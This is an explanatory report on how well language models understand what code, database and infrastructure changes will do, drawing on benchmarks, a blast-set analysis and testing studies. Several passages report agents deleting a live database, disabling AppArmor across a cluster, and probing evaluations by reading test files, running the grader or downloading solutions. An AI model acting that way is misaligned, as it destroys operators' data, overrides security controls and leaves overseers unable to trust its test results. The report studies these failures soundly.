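The first row doesn't involve any false information. The synthetic programs already called their main function `f`, so their names had less information to lose. The other programs had informative names, which the models had evidently been using. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest drop from a wrong hint, from 74% to 42% on the human-written programs.

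These 2024 models had to answer almost immediately, in at most 200 tokens (the word fragments in which models write). A programmer who had to answer after one glance would trust the comments too. When Lam and colleagues let models reason first, the models did better. Three models trained to reason at length were affected even less by most of the changes, but they used two to three times as much text, and one of them, QwQ 32B, sometimes got stuck going over the contradiction repeatedly.

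Using comments as evidence is also usually sensible, since a function whose comment says it sorts orders by date probably does. A model that ignored every comment would do better on CodeCrash but might well do worse on practical programming tasks.

### When a wrong expectation does damage

The altered-rules experiments show that models rely on what symbols usually mean, as engineers do. An engineer working through a hundred lines in which `+` subtracts would make mistakes, and nobody would conclude that she doesn't know what addition is. A model that answers 5 for the counting loop has run it correctly by the rules of C, and its mistake is applying those rules instead of the altered ones. That is compatible with the probing evidence that models keep some record of a program's state, and even with the optimistic view that they have learned very well what ordinary code does.

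When the usual meaning of a text conflicts with what the text does in a particular place, a model may go with the usual meaning, even if its input contains the correct information. This weaker version of the sceptical view holds up better than the claim that models don't represent execution at all, which is too strong.

This matters in deployment when the same text does different things on different systems. Suppose the shop's developer wraps the column rename in a transaction so that she can undo it with `ROLLBACK`. In PostgreSQL, `ROLLBACK` restores the old name, but in MySQL the rename commits the transaction as soon as it runs, so `ROLLBACK` can't undo it. The difference is more dangerous with `killall`, which stops the processes with a given name on Linux but stops nearly every process on the machine on Solaris, an older Unix system.

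Both exceptions are well documented, so they probably appear many times in a model's training data. The model still has to identify which system it is on and apply the exception instead of the more common case.

Private tools are riskier. Suppose the shop has a script called `archive-orders`, which used to copy old orders to cheap storage and then delete them from the database. Last year the storage account closed and somebody disabled the copying step, so the script now just deletes orders. An agent that needs to free disk space opens the file, sees the name and a comment about safe archiving, and runs it. The sceptical view can explain this accident even though the agent had all the information it needed in the file, whereas if models merely lacked local facts, we would expect the accident only if the agent had never opened the file. Going by PLSemanticsBench, a strong reasoning model would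 probably notice the problem in a 20-line script but be less likely to notice it in an 800-line one.

Such cases may be rare. If 99 commands in 100 do what their names suggest, an agent that relies only on names will be right 99% of the time. But a human reviewer is likely to have the same expectations, so the reviewer is most likely to miss the 1% that the agent gets wrong.

Stating the exception in words helps. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, gave models vague requests such as "remove duplicates from a list", which could mean keeping the original order or sorting the result. Three example outputs showed which was wanted. Across 120 cases (20 such pairs of rules, each with six sets of inputs), the best model, Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning turned off, wrote the right program for both rules only 66% of the time. It failed mostly on the rule it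 was less likely to choose by default. When the prompt stated the rule, it got both right every time. For the shop, a line in the agent's instructions saying that `archive-orders` deletes orders permanently would probably help more than a test from which the agent could work it out.

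## The case that models lack facts about the particular system

If one line of instructions can prevent an accident, perhaps the model already understood everything else. On this view, current models know well enough what changes do in general but lack facts about the particular system, such as which programs read a table, what an access token permits, or where the backups are. A coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a software company, partly because it didn't know the last two. A senior engineer on her first day at the online shop would be in the same position. She knows that renaming a column can break reports, but nobody has told her about the finance team's reports.

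Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, puts this view strongly. His team at OpenAI spent five months building a product in which agents wrote all the code, about a million lines. When an agent failed, the engineers asked what its environment lacked. The fix was almost never to make the agent try harder. He writes that anything an agent can't access while it runs, such as a chat thread or a person's memory, "effectively doesn't exist". This is one team's experience, and few companies' systems are like its repository, which agents built from nothing and the team arranged to suit the agents.

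### What the agent can see

Su and colleagues make the view precise enough to calculate with. They describe a system at time $t$ by its state $s_t = (G_t^\star, x_t)$. Here $G_t^\star$ is the true dependency graph, with every component and every link between them, and $x_t$ records whether each component is working or broken. If $V$ is the set of components, the blast set of an action $a_t$ is

$$B(s_t, a_t) = \{\, c \in V \mid x_t(c) \text{ differs from } x_{t+1}(c) \,\}$$

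An action's blast set is the set of components whose working state it alters. The finance report is in the blast set from Monday afternoon, when the rename goes live, although nobody can tell until the report runs at two in the morning.

The agent sees the incomplete graph $G_t$ that a tool has extracted from the system and the results of any checks that somebody has already run, but it never sees $s_t$. Su and colleagues call the links missing from $G_t$ hidden channels, and the link between the finance report and the `total` column could easily be one.

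In their simulated systems, the extraction tool misses 60% of the links where a service reads from a database and 35% of the calls from one service to another, but finds every dependency that a program declares in its list of required packages. The researchers chose these rates to imitate real tools, which can parse a package list reliably but may not recognise a column name inside a class definition.

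### Why following the graph is not enough

The usual way to predict a blast set without running anything is static reachability. It starts from whatever the change modifies, follows the links backwards to everything that depends on it, directly or through other components, and marks all of it as broken:

$$R(G_t, a_t) = \{\, u \in V : u \text{ has a dependency path to the target of } a_t \,\}$$

Static reachability predicts too much breakage because a component can depend on something and still tolerate a change to it. Suppose the shop's warehouse has a screen that fetches every column of the orders table and displays whatever comes back. After the rename, one heading changes and the screen still works, but static reachability marks it as broken. It also can't rank two changes that have the same dependants, even if one is nearly harmless.

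Hidden channels cause the opposite error. In the simulated systems, 34.8% of the breakages were in components that static reachability could not find because the graph lacked a link. That figure partly reflects the rates the researchers chose for the simulation, so their tests on real open-source libraries are better evidence. They changed a library, confirmed that its own tests still passed, and then ran the tests of other packages that use it. In 137 of 984 trials, the change broke something that the extracted graph had missed.

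A more complete graph would not fix everything either, because the simulation includes effects that follow no link. For example, shortening a timeout can break a service that calls several others, because of how long the calls take.

### The error floor

Suppose 100 companies have systems that look identical to an agent, and the agent proposes the same rename in each. The rename breaks the finance report in 30 of them but not in the other 70. Since the agent has the same information every time, any fixed rule will lead it to make the same prediction every time. It will be wrong 70 times if it predicts a break and 30 times if it predicts no break. Guessing at random can't bring the average below 30 errors, because an agent that predicts a break with probability $q$ makes $30 + 40q$ errors on average. The limit applies to any predictor with this information, including a human engineer.

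Su and colleagues prove the corresponding result for predictions in the form of probabilities. Say the agent gives the report a probability $f$ of breaking, and its penalty is the squared difference between $f$ and the outcome (1 for a break, 0 otherwise). If the report breaks in a share $p$ of the lookalike systems, the average penalty is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

The best forecast is $f = p$. With $p = 0.3$, that still leaves a penalty of 0.21.

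The two terms on the right correspond to two kinds of ignorance. The term $(f-p)^2$ depends on how well the agent judges what usually happens in systems like this one, so better general understanding can reduce it to zero. Only more facts about the particular system can reduce $p(1-p)$. If $p$ is 0.3 and a model puts the chance of a break at 10%, its penalty is 0.25, and poor judgement accounts for only 0.04 of that. People who think models mainly lack local facts are in effect claiming that most of the penalty in real cases also comes from $p(1-p)$. The algebra can't establish this, because if the visible graph settled which components break, $p$ would always be 0 or 1, $p(1-p)$ would be zero, and every error would be a misjudgement.

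An agent that knows only that 30% of the reports will break can still make a sensible decision. Su and colleagues set the cost of updating a report beforehand at 0.05 and the cost of leaving it broken at 0.25. The agent should therefore update the report in all 100 systems, at a total cost of 5, because doing nothing would cost 7.5. An agent that knew which 30 reports would break would update only those, at a cost of 1.5. Knowing which reports will break is thus worth up to 3.5 across the 100 systems, or 0.035 per system, and a check that reliably provides this information is worth running if it costs less than that.

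Anything that helps to tell the 100 systems apart lowers the minimum number of errors. Suppose the agent searches each finance team's repository for `total` and finds it in 35 systems, of which 28 break. Of the other 65, 2 break. If the agent predicts a break wherever the word appears, it raises 7 false alarms and misses 2 breaks, for 9 errors instead of 30. Records of past failures can also help. An old support ticket about a company's revenue report failing after a database change would suggest that another failure is more likely there. A trial run on a faithful copy of the system, with the finance report included, would remove the remaining errors.

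### Why the agent lacked the fact

Sometimes an agent could have looked up the missing fact, so the failure is its own. Agents often don't look. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) covers 287 tasks from real software projects, such as finding the cause of an error or the other files that a reviewer's comment affects. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 opened none of the relevant files in 27% to 35% of the tasks, depending on the model. The benchmark identifies relevant files largely from what the projects' developers did, so an agent might sometimes not have needed them.

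Two other benchmarks also suggest that models lack facts about the particular system. The tasks in *CrossSWE* (2026) require changes to several repositories at once, as the rename did, and the most common failure was that the changes didn't fit together. In *LoLBench* (2026), which tests large proposals on large software systems, the main failure across 28 agents was incomplete knowledge of how a change related to other modules. The equivalent of 30.9 failures per agent came from finding the right code, and 25.3 from editing it.

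Other facts are not written down anywhere. The shop's accountant might download the orders every quarter into a spreadsheet that needs a column called `total`, and she might be the only person who knows this. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) argues that agents can't reach knowledge that people acquire by taking part in a workplace, and that agents can't ask for clarification in conversation. Whether an agent can ask depends on its harness. An agent with access to the company chat could ask whether anyone uses the column, and the accountant might reply.

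Developers' intentions can also go unrecorded. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* tested this by removing the deployment files from three applications and asking GPT Codex 5.3 to write new ones from the rest of the repository. All three applications ran, one after a version update. The model identified the services and databases each application needed, but it left out the separate networks and port restrictions that the developers had used to limit access. The paper treats these as intentions that the code doesn't reveal. That explanation is only partly convincing, because the model also left out routine practices such as caching dependencies between builds, which a good engineer would include without knowing anything about the company.

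Finally, a fact can change after the agent has checked it. The agent might confirm at two o'clock that nothing reads `total`, the finance team might deploy its report at three, and the rename might go live at four. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents working on the same virtual machine. One wants to delete it permanently, and the other wants to delete it and create a replacement. Each acts sensibly on what it can see, but the outcome depends on which acts first. If the replacing agent does, the deleting agent's first attempt fails, and it keeps retrying until it destroys the replacement. If the deleting agent does, the replacing agent finds the machine gone and recreates it.

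The researchers argue that better reasoning can't solve this because an agent can reason only from the information the cloud system gives it. They propose a software layer that tracks pending operations, blocks conflicting ones and notifies each agent of the conflict. Without such a layer, an agent can check again just before it acts, which shortens the time between checking and acting but doesn't eliminate it.

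Written notes go out of date too. Lopopolo's team first put everything its agents needed to know into one large instruction file. The file became stale almost immediately, and it took up context the agents needed for the task. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents, and it runs another agent to find pages that no longer match the code.

### Whether supplying facts helps

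Giving agents facts about a repository seems to make little difference on ordinary coding tasks, which suggests that a lack of such facts is not the main reason they fail at them. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested the files that many projects now keep to tell agents about a repository. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its tasks without such a file and 55.6% with the file always in its prompt. Codex solved 58.8% without a file and 56.9% with one. Khatri also looked at failures that had come close to passing and attributed them to a lack of skill. In one, the agent built a whole optimisation step correctly except for a bug. In *SWE Context Bench* (2026), ideal summaries of related past work raised the share of problems that GPT-5.3 Codex solved from 22.60% to only 23.94%.

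These results count against the broad claim that coding agents fail mostly because they lack context, but they are less relevant to the finance report. Khatri's files contained general guidance, such as coding conventions and architectural notes, but didn't list who reads which table. The tests that decided success came from the same repository as the task, so they wouldn't have detected damage elsewhere. The study was also small. Khatri calculated that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 percentage points. It also doesn't show whether giving the agent a task-specific fact that it couldn't infer would help.

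Su and colleagues tested something closer to that on real libraries. When they gave their small trained predictor information about how each dependent package used the changed code, its score on hidden channels rose from 0.142 to 0.198, where 1 is perfect. The local information helped that model but left most of the problem unsolved.

### Knowing what to look up

A sceptic can reply that understanding consequences includes knowing which facts to look up. The senior engineer on her first day doesn't know about the finance report either, but she knows that someone may be using a column, so she asks who reads it before renaming it. If an agent could have found the report with one search but didn't think to search, it is odd to say that it understood enough and only lacked a fact.

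There is evidence that a model can be good at solving problems but bad at identifying missing facts. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models reasoning problems with one necessary fact missing, and found that they had trouble choosing the right question even when they could solve the complete problem. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to problems with several missing facts. On logic problems, models almost always detected that something was missing. But when two facts were missing, no model picked exactly the right pair more than 40% of the time, and when three were missing, none picked the right set more than 20% of the time. Telling the models how many facts they needed helped only a little. The models answered correctly when given the missing values.

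That test rewards finding the answer in few steps, which matters less in software. An agent can search every repository it has access to for `total` in a few seconds, without knowing which one matters. Choosing what to check becomes important when the search returns 4,000 results, or when the only way to learn something is to interrupt the accountant.

An experiment could distinguish between the two views. Researchers would build many simulated companies with identical website repositories, but only some would have a report that the rename would break. They would then ask a model to predict the blast set, varying only where the model could find the finance team's code.

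| Where the finance team's code is | What poor predictions would show |
|---|---|
| Nowhere the model can look | If they are worse than the error floor, the model misjudges what usually happens |
| In the prompt | The model can't work out the effect even with the facts |
| In a repository the model can search | If they are worse than with the code in the prompt, the model doesn't find the facts it needs |

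Some of the companies should have a report that reads the column but still works after the rename. Otherwise a model could succeed by flagging every file that contains the word `total`.

Joo and Kim (2026) came closest to this experiment in *Narrow and Deep*. They asked four open-weight models to interpret readings from an industrial air-drying plant and diagnose its past incidents. Adding a text about the plant to the prompt raised the share of trials in which the models avoided the most tempting mistake from 60.5% to 80.2%. The share rose by 45 to 70 percentage points on the three tasks whose answers were in the text. On two diagnosis tasks whose lessons the text omitted, it rose by 13 points on one and fell by 3 on the other.

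They then gave the models lessons that the plant's operators had learned from two of the incidents, either in the prompt or in a journal that the models could search. With the lesson in the prompt, the average scores on the two tasks were 0.885 and 1.019, where 1 is full marks without the bonus. With the lesson only in the journal, the averages were 0.642 and 0.856. The models used the search tool in 4 of those 24 trials.

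This supports the sceptic's reply for most of these models, since they could use the lesson but rarely looked for it. It is weaker evidence about technical changes, because the models were explaining a past incident and the lesson came from that incident, so putting it in the prompt revealed part of the answer. GLM-5.2, by far the largest of the four models, did find the lesson in several trials, and its score barely changed. If stronger models also get better at looking things up in software, the remaining mistakes will increasingly involve facts that no search would find, like the accountant's spreadsheet.

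## The case for testing a change instead of trusting the model's knowledge

If the accountant's spreadsheet stopped working during a test, nobody would have to search for it. Many engineers would say that testing can reveal most of what a model might not know in the same way. For decades, people have deployed changes they only half understood, and they have built checks that catch the damage no matter who wrote the change.

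A test can also settle the outcome of a change when the facts available to a model don't. The model can only guess, but making the change in a faithful copy of the company's system and running the finance report shows what happens.

The usual checks, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, would have found different things at the online shop:

| Check | How it works | What it would find in the rename |
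|---|---|---|
| Linting | A program reads the change and looks for known kinds of mistake | Nothing, because the SQL is valid |
| Dry run | A tool compares the change with the current state and lists what it would alter | One column gets a new name |
| Formal verification | A solver tries to prove a stated property from a logical model of the system | The broken report, if the model includes it |
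| Trial deployment | Someone makes the change in a copy of the system | The broken report, if the copy includes it and someone runs it |
| Staged release | Someone makes the change for a few users or machines first and watches for trouble | Little, because everyone shares one orders table |

### Deploying cloud templates and returning the errors

Infrastructure as code is a good place to try this approach, because the cloud platform accepts or rejects what a model writes. In *SWE-InfraBench*, Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 benchmark, IaC-Eval, in which GPT-4 wrote a correct Terraform program for only 19.36% of the scenarios, although it scored 86.6% on a Python benchmark.

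*IaC Generation with LLMs* (Tarasova et al., 2025) reports that IaC-Eval checks whether the Terraform is syntactically correct and then compares its dependency graph with a specification of what the user wanted, without deploying anything. The paper's own benchmark, which asks for edits to existing cloud code, also runs its tests on the generated template, because deploying takes time and money. The best of 20 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 34% of those edits, though that score is now mainly of historical interest.

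Zhang and colleagues deployed their templates using a framework called IaCGen, which first checks formatting, such as indentation and quotation marks. A second tool checks the template against Amazon's schema, which lists the properties each kind of resource can have. IaCGen then creates the resources in a real Amazon account, checks that they work, and deletes them. Deployment is worth the expense because 42.7% of the templates with correct syntax failed at that stage. A template might name an outdated machine image, for example, which a linter would not detect.

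When a template fails, IaCGen sends the model the name of the failed stage and prompts it for a new version. After two such attempts at a stage, it sends the full error message for up to four more attempts. The table shows the percentage of tasks for which a model had produced a deployable template.

| Model | First attempt | Within 5 | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 30.2% | 64.9% | 91.6% | 95.5% |
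| Claude 3.7 | 26.8% | 66.7% | 86.9% | 92.8% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% | 39.0% | 66.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 42.9% | 54.6% | 55.2% |
| Average of all six models | 24.6% | 51.6% | 70.7% | 74.8% |

(Every model passed 90% within 25 attempts, but only with hints from a cloud engineer who had a working template to look at.)

This is good evidence for the engineers, because Claude 3.5 failed to write a deployable template on its first attempt 70% of the time but nearly always produced one in the end. The same kind of feedback did much less for GPT-4o, which almost stopped improving after ten attempts. Palavalli and Santolucito (2024) saw something similar in *Using a Feedback Loop for LLM-based Infrastructure as Code Generation*, when they sent a linter's output back to GPT-4o. Across 165 templates, the number of errors stopped falling after about five rounds, because some of the repairs introduced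 new errors. What the model knows still matters, because it has to understand an error message to benefit from it.

The most common error in Zhang and colleagues' experiment also shows how a test can mislead. Models often left a blank for the name of a network or a login key, as if these already existed. The test account had neither, so the deployment failed. But the shop already has a network, with the orders database on it, and a template for a new server there should take that network's name as an input. If a model fixes the error by creating a new network, the template will pass the test, but in production the server won't be able to reach the database until somebody connects the two networks.

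### Deployable, but not what the user wanted

Only about a quarter of the final templates matched what the user had asked for. A cloud engineer listed the necessary resources and settings for 51 of the tasks. On average, 58.8% of the templates had all the resources and 40.5% had all the settings, but a template needed both to count as a match. Deployment can't detect this kind of failure because Amazon's servers have no record of what the user wanted. Palavalli and Santolucito point out that even an empty file satisfies the schema.

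The 8.4% of templates that passed every applicable security check is a low figure that exaggerates how insecure the templates were, because one missing setting is enough to fail a template and some settings matter much more than others. The templates passed 75.3% of the individual checks. If the checks were independent and each had that chance of passing, a template that faced nine of them would pass them all about 8% of the time.

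Functional tests are especially bad at finding missing restrictions. The model-written deployment files in *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* lacked the barriers that the developers had put between services. All three applications still passed a test that sent web requests through them and checked the results, because removing a barrier doesn't make any of those requests fail.

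Newer models show the same gaps between levels. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) collected 510 Terraform files from each of seven models, including GPT-5.4 and two large models from 2025. They checked whether each file was valid, tried a dry run with `terraform plan`, and ran two security scanners, Trivy and Checkov. A file passed Trivy if the scanner found no problem of medium severity or worse, and passed Checkov if it broke none of Checkov's rules.

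| Check | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid Terraform | 85.3% | 80.4% | 78.6% |
| Successful dry run, among valid files | 73.1% | 88.5% | 75.6% |
| Trivy, with detailed security instructions | 16.4% | 92.5% | 79.2% |
| Checkov, with detailed security instructions | 1.4% | 23.1% | 1.9% |

Most of the failed dry runs were fairly harmless. Across all seven models, 346 of the 413 failures came from a missing variable value, which the person running Terraform could have supplied. A dry run can also catch real mistakes that validation misses, such as a reference to an undeclared resource (*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, 2026).

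The scanner results depended heavily on the prompt. When it didn't mention security, none of these three models passed Checkov, and none passed Trivy more than five times. The detailed instructions listed the scanners' rules and the settings they required. Claude Opus 4 could evidently write most of those settings, but it rarely did so unasked. GPT-5.4 did worse with the detailed instructions than with general advice about encryption and access, passing Trivy 24 times instead of 51. Vargas and colleagues attribute this to the scanner, which had trouble resolving the references in more elaborate files, so a failed check can mean that the check itself needs fixing.

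### Six routers

The benefit of checking the running system is clearer with network settings. In *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations*, Politis (2026) asked three free chatbots to configure six emulated Cisco routers, split into two groups of three like the networks of two separate organisations. Each router keeps a routing table, which lists the networks it can reach. Routers within a group share their routes through a protocol called OSPF, and one border router in each group exchanges routes with the other group through another protocol, BGP.

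Politis first configured everything by hand until every router could reach all the networks in both groups, and kept the six routing tables as a reference. Politis then gave each chatbot a diagram of the network and the same short request, pasted the commands from its first reply into the routers, and compared the resulting tables with the reference. Each router should have learned routes to six networks besides those connected directly to it.

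| Chatbot | Routes on each border router | Routes on each inner router |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Gemini (Gemini 3 Flash) | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Le Chat (Mistral Medium 3) | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

In Gemini's configuration, the border routers advertised their own group's networks to the other group but didn't pass on the routes they received in return, so the four inner routers had no routes to the other group. A message from a computer attached to one border router would reach the far end of the other group, but the reply would be lost because the last router had no route back. A syntax check would not have caught the fault because it was a missing instruction.

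Comparing the commands with a correct set would also have been unreliable. Politis gives two ways to turn on OSPF that have the same effect but a textual similarity score of only 0.55, where 1 means identical.

The study used one network, one prompt and one reply from each chatbot, so we can't tell from ChatGPT's perfect score how often it would succeed. The comparison covers only whether a route exists, not what happens when a cable fails. Politis also chose not to penalise Le Chat for giving the two groups different identification numbers from those in the diagram. Politis could compare the tables with a reference only because the network already worked, and a company with a working network wouldn't need the chatbot.

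### Letting a solver do the reasoning

A company without a reference can still state a property that any correct configuration must have, such as that every network can reach every other. A solver can check that property without sending a single message, provided someone has written a formal model of the network. The model consists of facts, such as which ports connect, and rules, such as how a router chooses a path. To prove a statement $q$ from a set of facts and rules $Th$, the solver assumes that $q$ is false and looks for a contradiction:

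$$Th \models q \quad \text{if} \quad Th \land \lnot q \text{ has no stable model}$$

A stable model is, roughly, a complete state of the network that fits all the facts and rules. If no such state makes $q$ false, then $q$ must be true.

Few companies have a formal model of their network, because writing one takes rare expertise and the network keeps changing. *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them* (Hè and Apostolaki, 2026) argues that language models should write the formal model and leave the reasoning to the solver. In the paper's system, TypoNet, a language model turns the network's own records into logical rules. A second component looks for evidence against each rule, such as a measurement showing that two machines can't reach each other when the rule implies they can. It sends each counterexample back to the language model to repair the rule.

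On an emulated network of 515 devices, this took three hours and cost $18.60. The language model wrote 121 of the 128 resulting rules, which together matched 97.4% of the network's behaviour in held-out test cases. Without the attempts at refutation, the rules matched 41%. That difference strongly supports checking the model's first ideas about how the network behaved, which looked plausible but were often useless.

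In one of Hè and Apostolaki's examples, an operator plans to take a port on a core device out of service. A switch uses that port for video traffic, which has a backup route, and for control traffic, which doesn't. The solver found that the video would move to a link that was already dropping data and would get worse, while the control traffic would stop, both at that switch and at another that depended on it. Reaching this result took 23 rules across 11 network hops. Each of the four questions they put to the solver took at most 34 milliseconds.

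A language model that was given the same facts but had to reply immediately answered only the single-hop question correctly. That comparison is a little unfair, because an agent could have written a short program to trace the connections.

Hè and Apostolaki's test of fault-finding is more informative, because there the models worked as agents. GPT-5.6 Sol had to name the faulty devices in 96 incidents. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed faults and wrongly blamed devices and has a maximum of 1, was 0.672 without help, 0.710 with TypoNet's rules as text, and 0.757 when it could query the solver. So a little under half of the improvement came from having the rules, and the rest came from having the solver apply them. This suggests that even a strong model doesn't reliably draw every conclusion from the information it is given.

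A proof about a model of a network applies to the network only while the two match. Hè and Apostolaki warn that an outdated model is worse than none, because the solver may certify something that is no longer true. They also say that features specific to one manufacturer's equipment, which the general rules leave out, cause over 30% of failures in live networks. If the shop's dependency graph left out the finance report, a solver would validly prove from that graph that nothing outside the website reads `total`, but the change would still break the report.

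### Tasks that have no check

Masood and Nofal (2026), in *Can You Check That?*, studied which network tasks allow a cheap automatic check at all. If $P(x,y)$ means that $y$ is a correct answer to the request $x$, and $s$ is whatever the check may look up about the network, they want a test $Q$ such that

$$P(x,y) \Rightarrow Q(x,y,s)$$

Every correct answer passes such a test, but a wrong answer can pass too. Suppose a request says that Barcelona can reach subnet A and Geneva can reach subnet B. Masood and Nofal's check for this task tests whether the output mentions only places and subnets from the request and has about the right number of rules. An output that lets Barcelona reach B and Geneva reach A would pass.

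The checks were tested on the combined answers of seven small language models, and doubtful cases were sent to GPT-5.5. The last column shows how many of the accepted answers were wrong.

| Task | What the check looks for | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Finding contradictions in a list of requirements | The same connection both allowed and forbidden | 0% |
| Translating requirements into formal rules | Only names from the request, and enough rules | 5.6% |
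| Turning log entries into general templates | A template that can reproduce the original entry | 14.4% to 30.0% |

The paper found no way to check answers to multiple-choice questions about telecommunications, because a wrong option looks just as well formed as the right one. Its system scored 78.2% on those questions, compared with 84.2% for GPT-5.5 alone.

The percentages in the table depend on the models as well as the checks. Suppose a share $e$ of a model's answers are wrong, and a share $m$ of the wrong ones pass the check, along with all the right ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

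$$\frac{em}{1 - e + em}$$

If a test misses a fifth of wrong answers and the model is wrong 25% of the time, about 6% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, that figure falls to 0.2%. So even a team with good tests benefits from a model that is right more often.

Repeated attempts make this more important. If a model that never gets the task right made ten independent attempts, the same check would accept at least one wrong answer 89% of the time. An agent that receives feedback makes more purposeful attempts than that, but the feedback steers it towards whatever the check measures. This may partly explain why IaCGen's templates deployed successfully much more often than they gave users what they wanted.

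Whether the team can check the rename depends on what it has available. The claim "Nothing else reads `total`" looks equally plausible whether it is true or false, so the team can't judge it from the wording alone. If the team can run every program the company owns against a copy of the database, the claim becomes one of the easier ones to test.

### What a check misses if it runs too early

Some changes work at first and cause trouble later. Gao and colleagues tested 18 pairings of model and agent program on InfraBench. On separate sets of checks, the pairings scored 91.5% for whether the system worked immediately, 80.9% for whether a repair survived a restart or a fresh application of the configuration, and 38.9% for cleaning up leftovers.

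The strongest pairing, Claude Fable 5 with Claude Code, averaged 89.2% across the tasks, but only 28 of its 36 attempts were perfect.

One of the two tasks with cleanup checks recreates an incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server's identity no longer matched the central registry and users couldn't get their data. Many agents restored access, but only 1 of 54 attempts removed a marker showing that the incident was still open. In the other task, which involves a job scheduler, agents passed 188 of 432 checks for problems such as leftover packages and incorrect limits.

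It is unclear whether the agents were asked to clean up, because Gao and colleagues don't print the instructions they gave and deliberately kept the grading criteria out of them. Their catalogue describes the university task as including closing the incident, but the agents may have read something less explicit. If nobody asked them to close it, leaving the marker alone could even be good judgement, since many operators would want a person to confirm the repair first. Leaving the incorrect limits in place is harder to excuse, because they were part of what had gone wrong. The durability results are more worrying than the cleanup results, because anyone who asks for a repair presumably wants it to last.

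A repair can also end too soon because the status display looks normal. Fifteen of the 18 pairings left hidden settings behind at least once. In a storage task, for instance, the cluster could look repaired while a separate setting still slowed recovery on one device.

Another InfraBench task shows why testing can't always replace knowledge. The agents had to recover a damaged database whose most recent changes were in a separate log. Opening the database can trigger a routine operation that discards the data the agent needs, yet thirteen pairings opened it at least once to see what was wrong before they had copied the log. An engineer who knew the risk would copy the log first, but an agent that relies on testing to discover it may lose the data on its first attempt.

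Gao and colleagues also had a language model review the agents' commands for dangerous actions, and 27 of 16,511 were flagged. Three involved destroying files, such as deleting a live copy of a database's data instead of reconciling it with the others. Two switched off AppArmor, a security system, across a seven-machine cluster because one rule set was in the way. The rate is low, but it isn't an estimate of how often agents do dangerous things, because the logs cover only 515 attempts and the review may have missed some actions.

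The other 22 flagged commands probed the evaluation itself, mostly by searching for the test files. One pairing ran the grading script and read its scores, and another downloaded the published solution twice. Passing a test means less when the agent has read the test beforehand, and an agent that works on the shop's staging system may well have access to the staging tests.

### Deciding what to test

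A dry run lists the changes a tool would make, based on the system state it can read at the time. It doesn't list the programs that will react to those changes, and somebody may alter the system before the real run.

A trial deployment can show those reactions, but only for what the copy contains. The shop's copy must not charge real cards or email real customers, so the team replaces those services with imitations, and the trial is only as accurate as the imitations. The copy probably has less traffic than the live site and contains made-up orders. Most trials also last minutes or hours, but some faults, such as a log file slowly filling a disk, take weeks to appear. The team could build a fuller copy and run it for longer, but doing that for every one-line change is impractical, so somebody has to judge which changes justify the effort.

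A staged release avoids the problem of imitations by using the real system. The shop can't rename a column for only some of its users, but it can keep the old column beside the new one and log every query that still reads `total`. The finance report would show up in the log after one night, even if nobody on the website team knew about it. The accountant downloads her orders only once a quarter, so if the team dropped the old column after watching the log for a month, they could easily break her spreadsheet. How long to keep watching depends on who might be using the column and how often, which the team can't learn from the log in advance.

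## How well models predict what programs and commands will do

Deciding whether a change needs a trial, or how long to watch a log before dropping a column, requires predicting what the change will do. Execution prediction benchmarks measure this ability by having a model give the result without running anything. The best models now make almost no mistakes on short programs, but they make many more on long runs, code from real projects and commands that change several things at once. On most of these tests, accuracy also depends heavily on whether the model can reason before it answers.

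### Short functions

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines that a good programmer should be able to work through in about a minute each. One function removes every "a" from the end of a string, then every "e" from the end of what remains. GPT-4 answered that "xxxxaaee" would become "xxxx". The function returns "xxxxaa", because the string ends in "e" and the first step removes nothing.

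GPT-4 correctly predicted 63% of the programs' outputs when it answered directly and 81% when it reasoned step by step. When asked to find an input that produces a given output, it scored 67% and 75%, respectively.

The results also showed that a model can get better at writing code without getting better at predicting what code will do. WizardCoder, a version of Meta's Code Llama with further training, scored 73.2% on the code-writing benchmark HumanEval, compared with 53.7% for the original, but it was not significantly better on CRUXEval.

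By 2026 the strongest models had nearly solved CRUXEval. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested 684 of the benchmark's functions, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each predicted 99% of the original outputs correctly. With ten new inputs for each function, Gemini 3 Pro still got 99% right, but GPT-5.2 fell to 80%. GPT-5.2 also fell to about 76% when only the variable names changed.

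A model that can work out a function's output for one input should be able to do so for another. CRUXEval has been public since 2024, so GPT-5.2 had probably seen some of the answers in training. The settings may also matter, because Spiess and colleagues left the commercial models on their defaults, which may give GPT-5.2 little or no reasoning. Even the much smaller GPT-5 Nano predicted the correct output for 97% of the new inputs.

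GPT-5.2 was right on every input for 56% of the functions. If its errors had been spread at random, that figure would have been about 10%, so it apparently handled some functions well and others badly.

When a new input made a function crash, GPT-5 Nano named the right error 72% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 49% and GPT-5.2 only 15%. The prompt asked for a return value, so an error was an awkward answer. A developer who asks what a migration will return could likewise get a plausible value for a migration that will crash.

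### Longer and more realistic code

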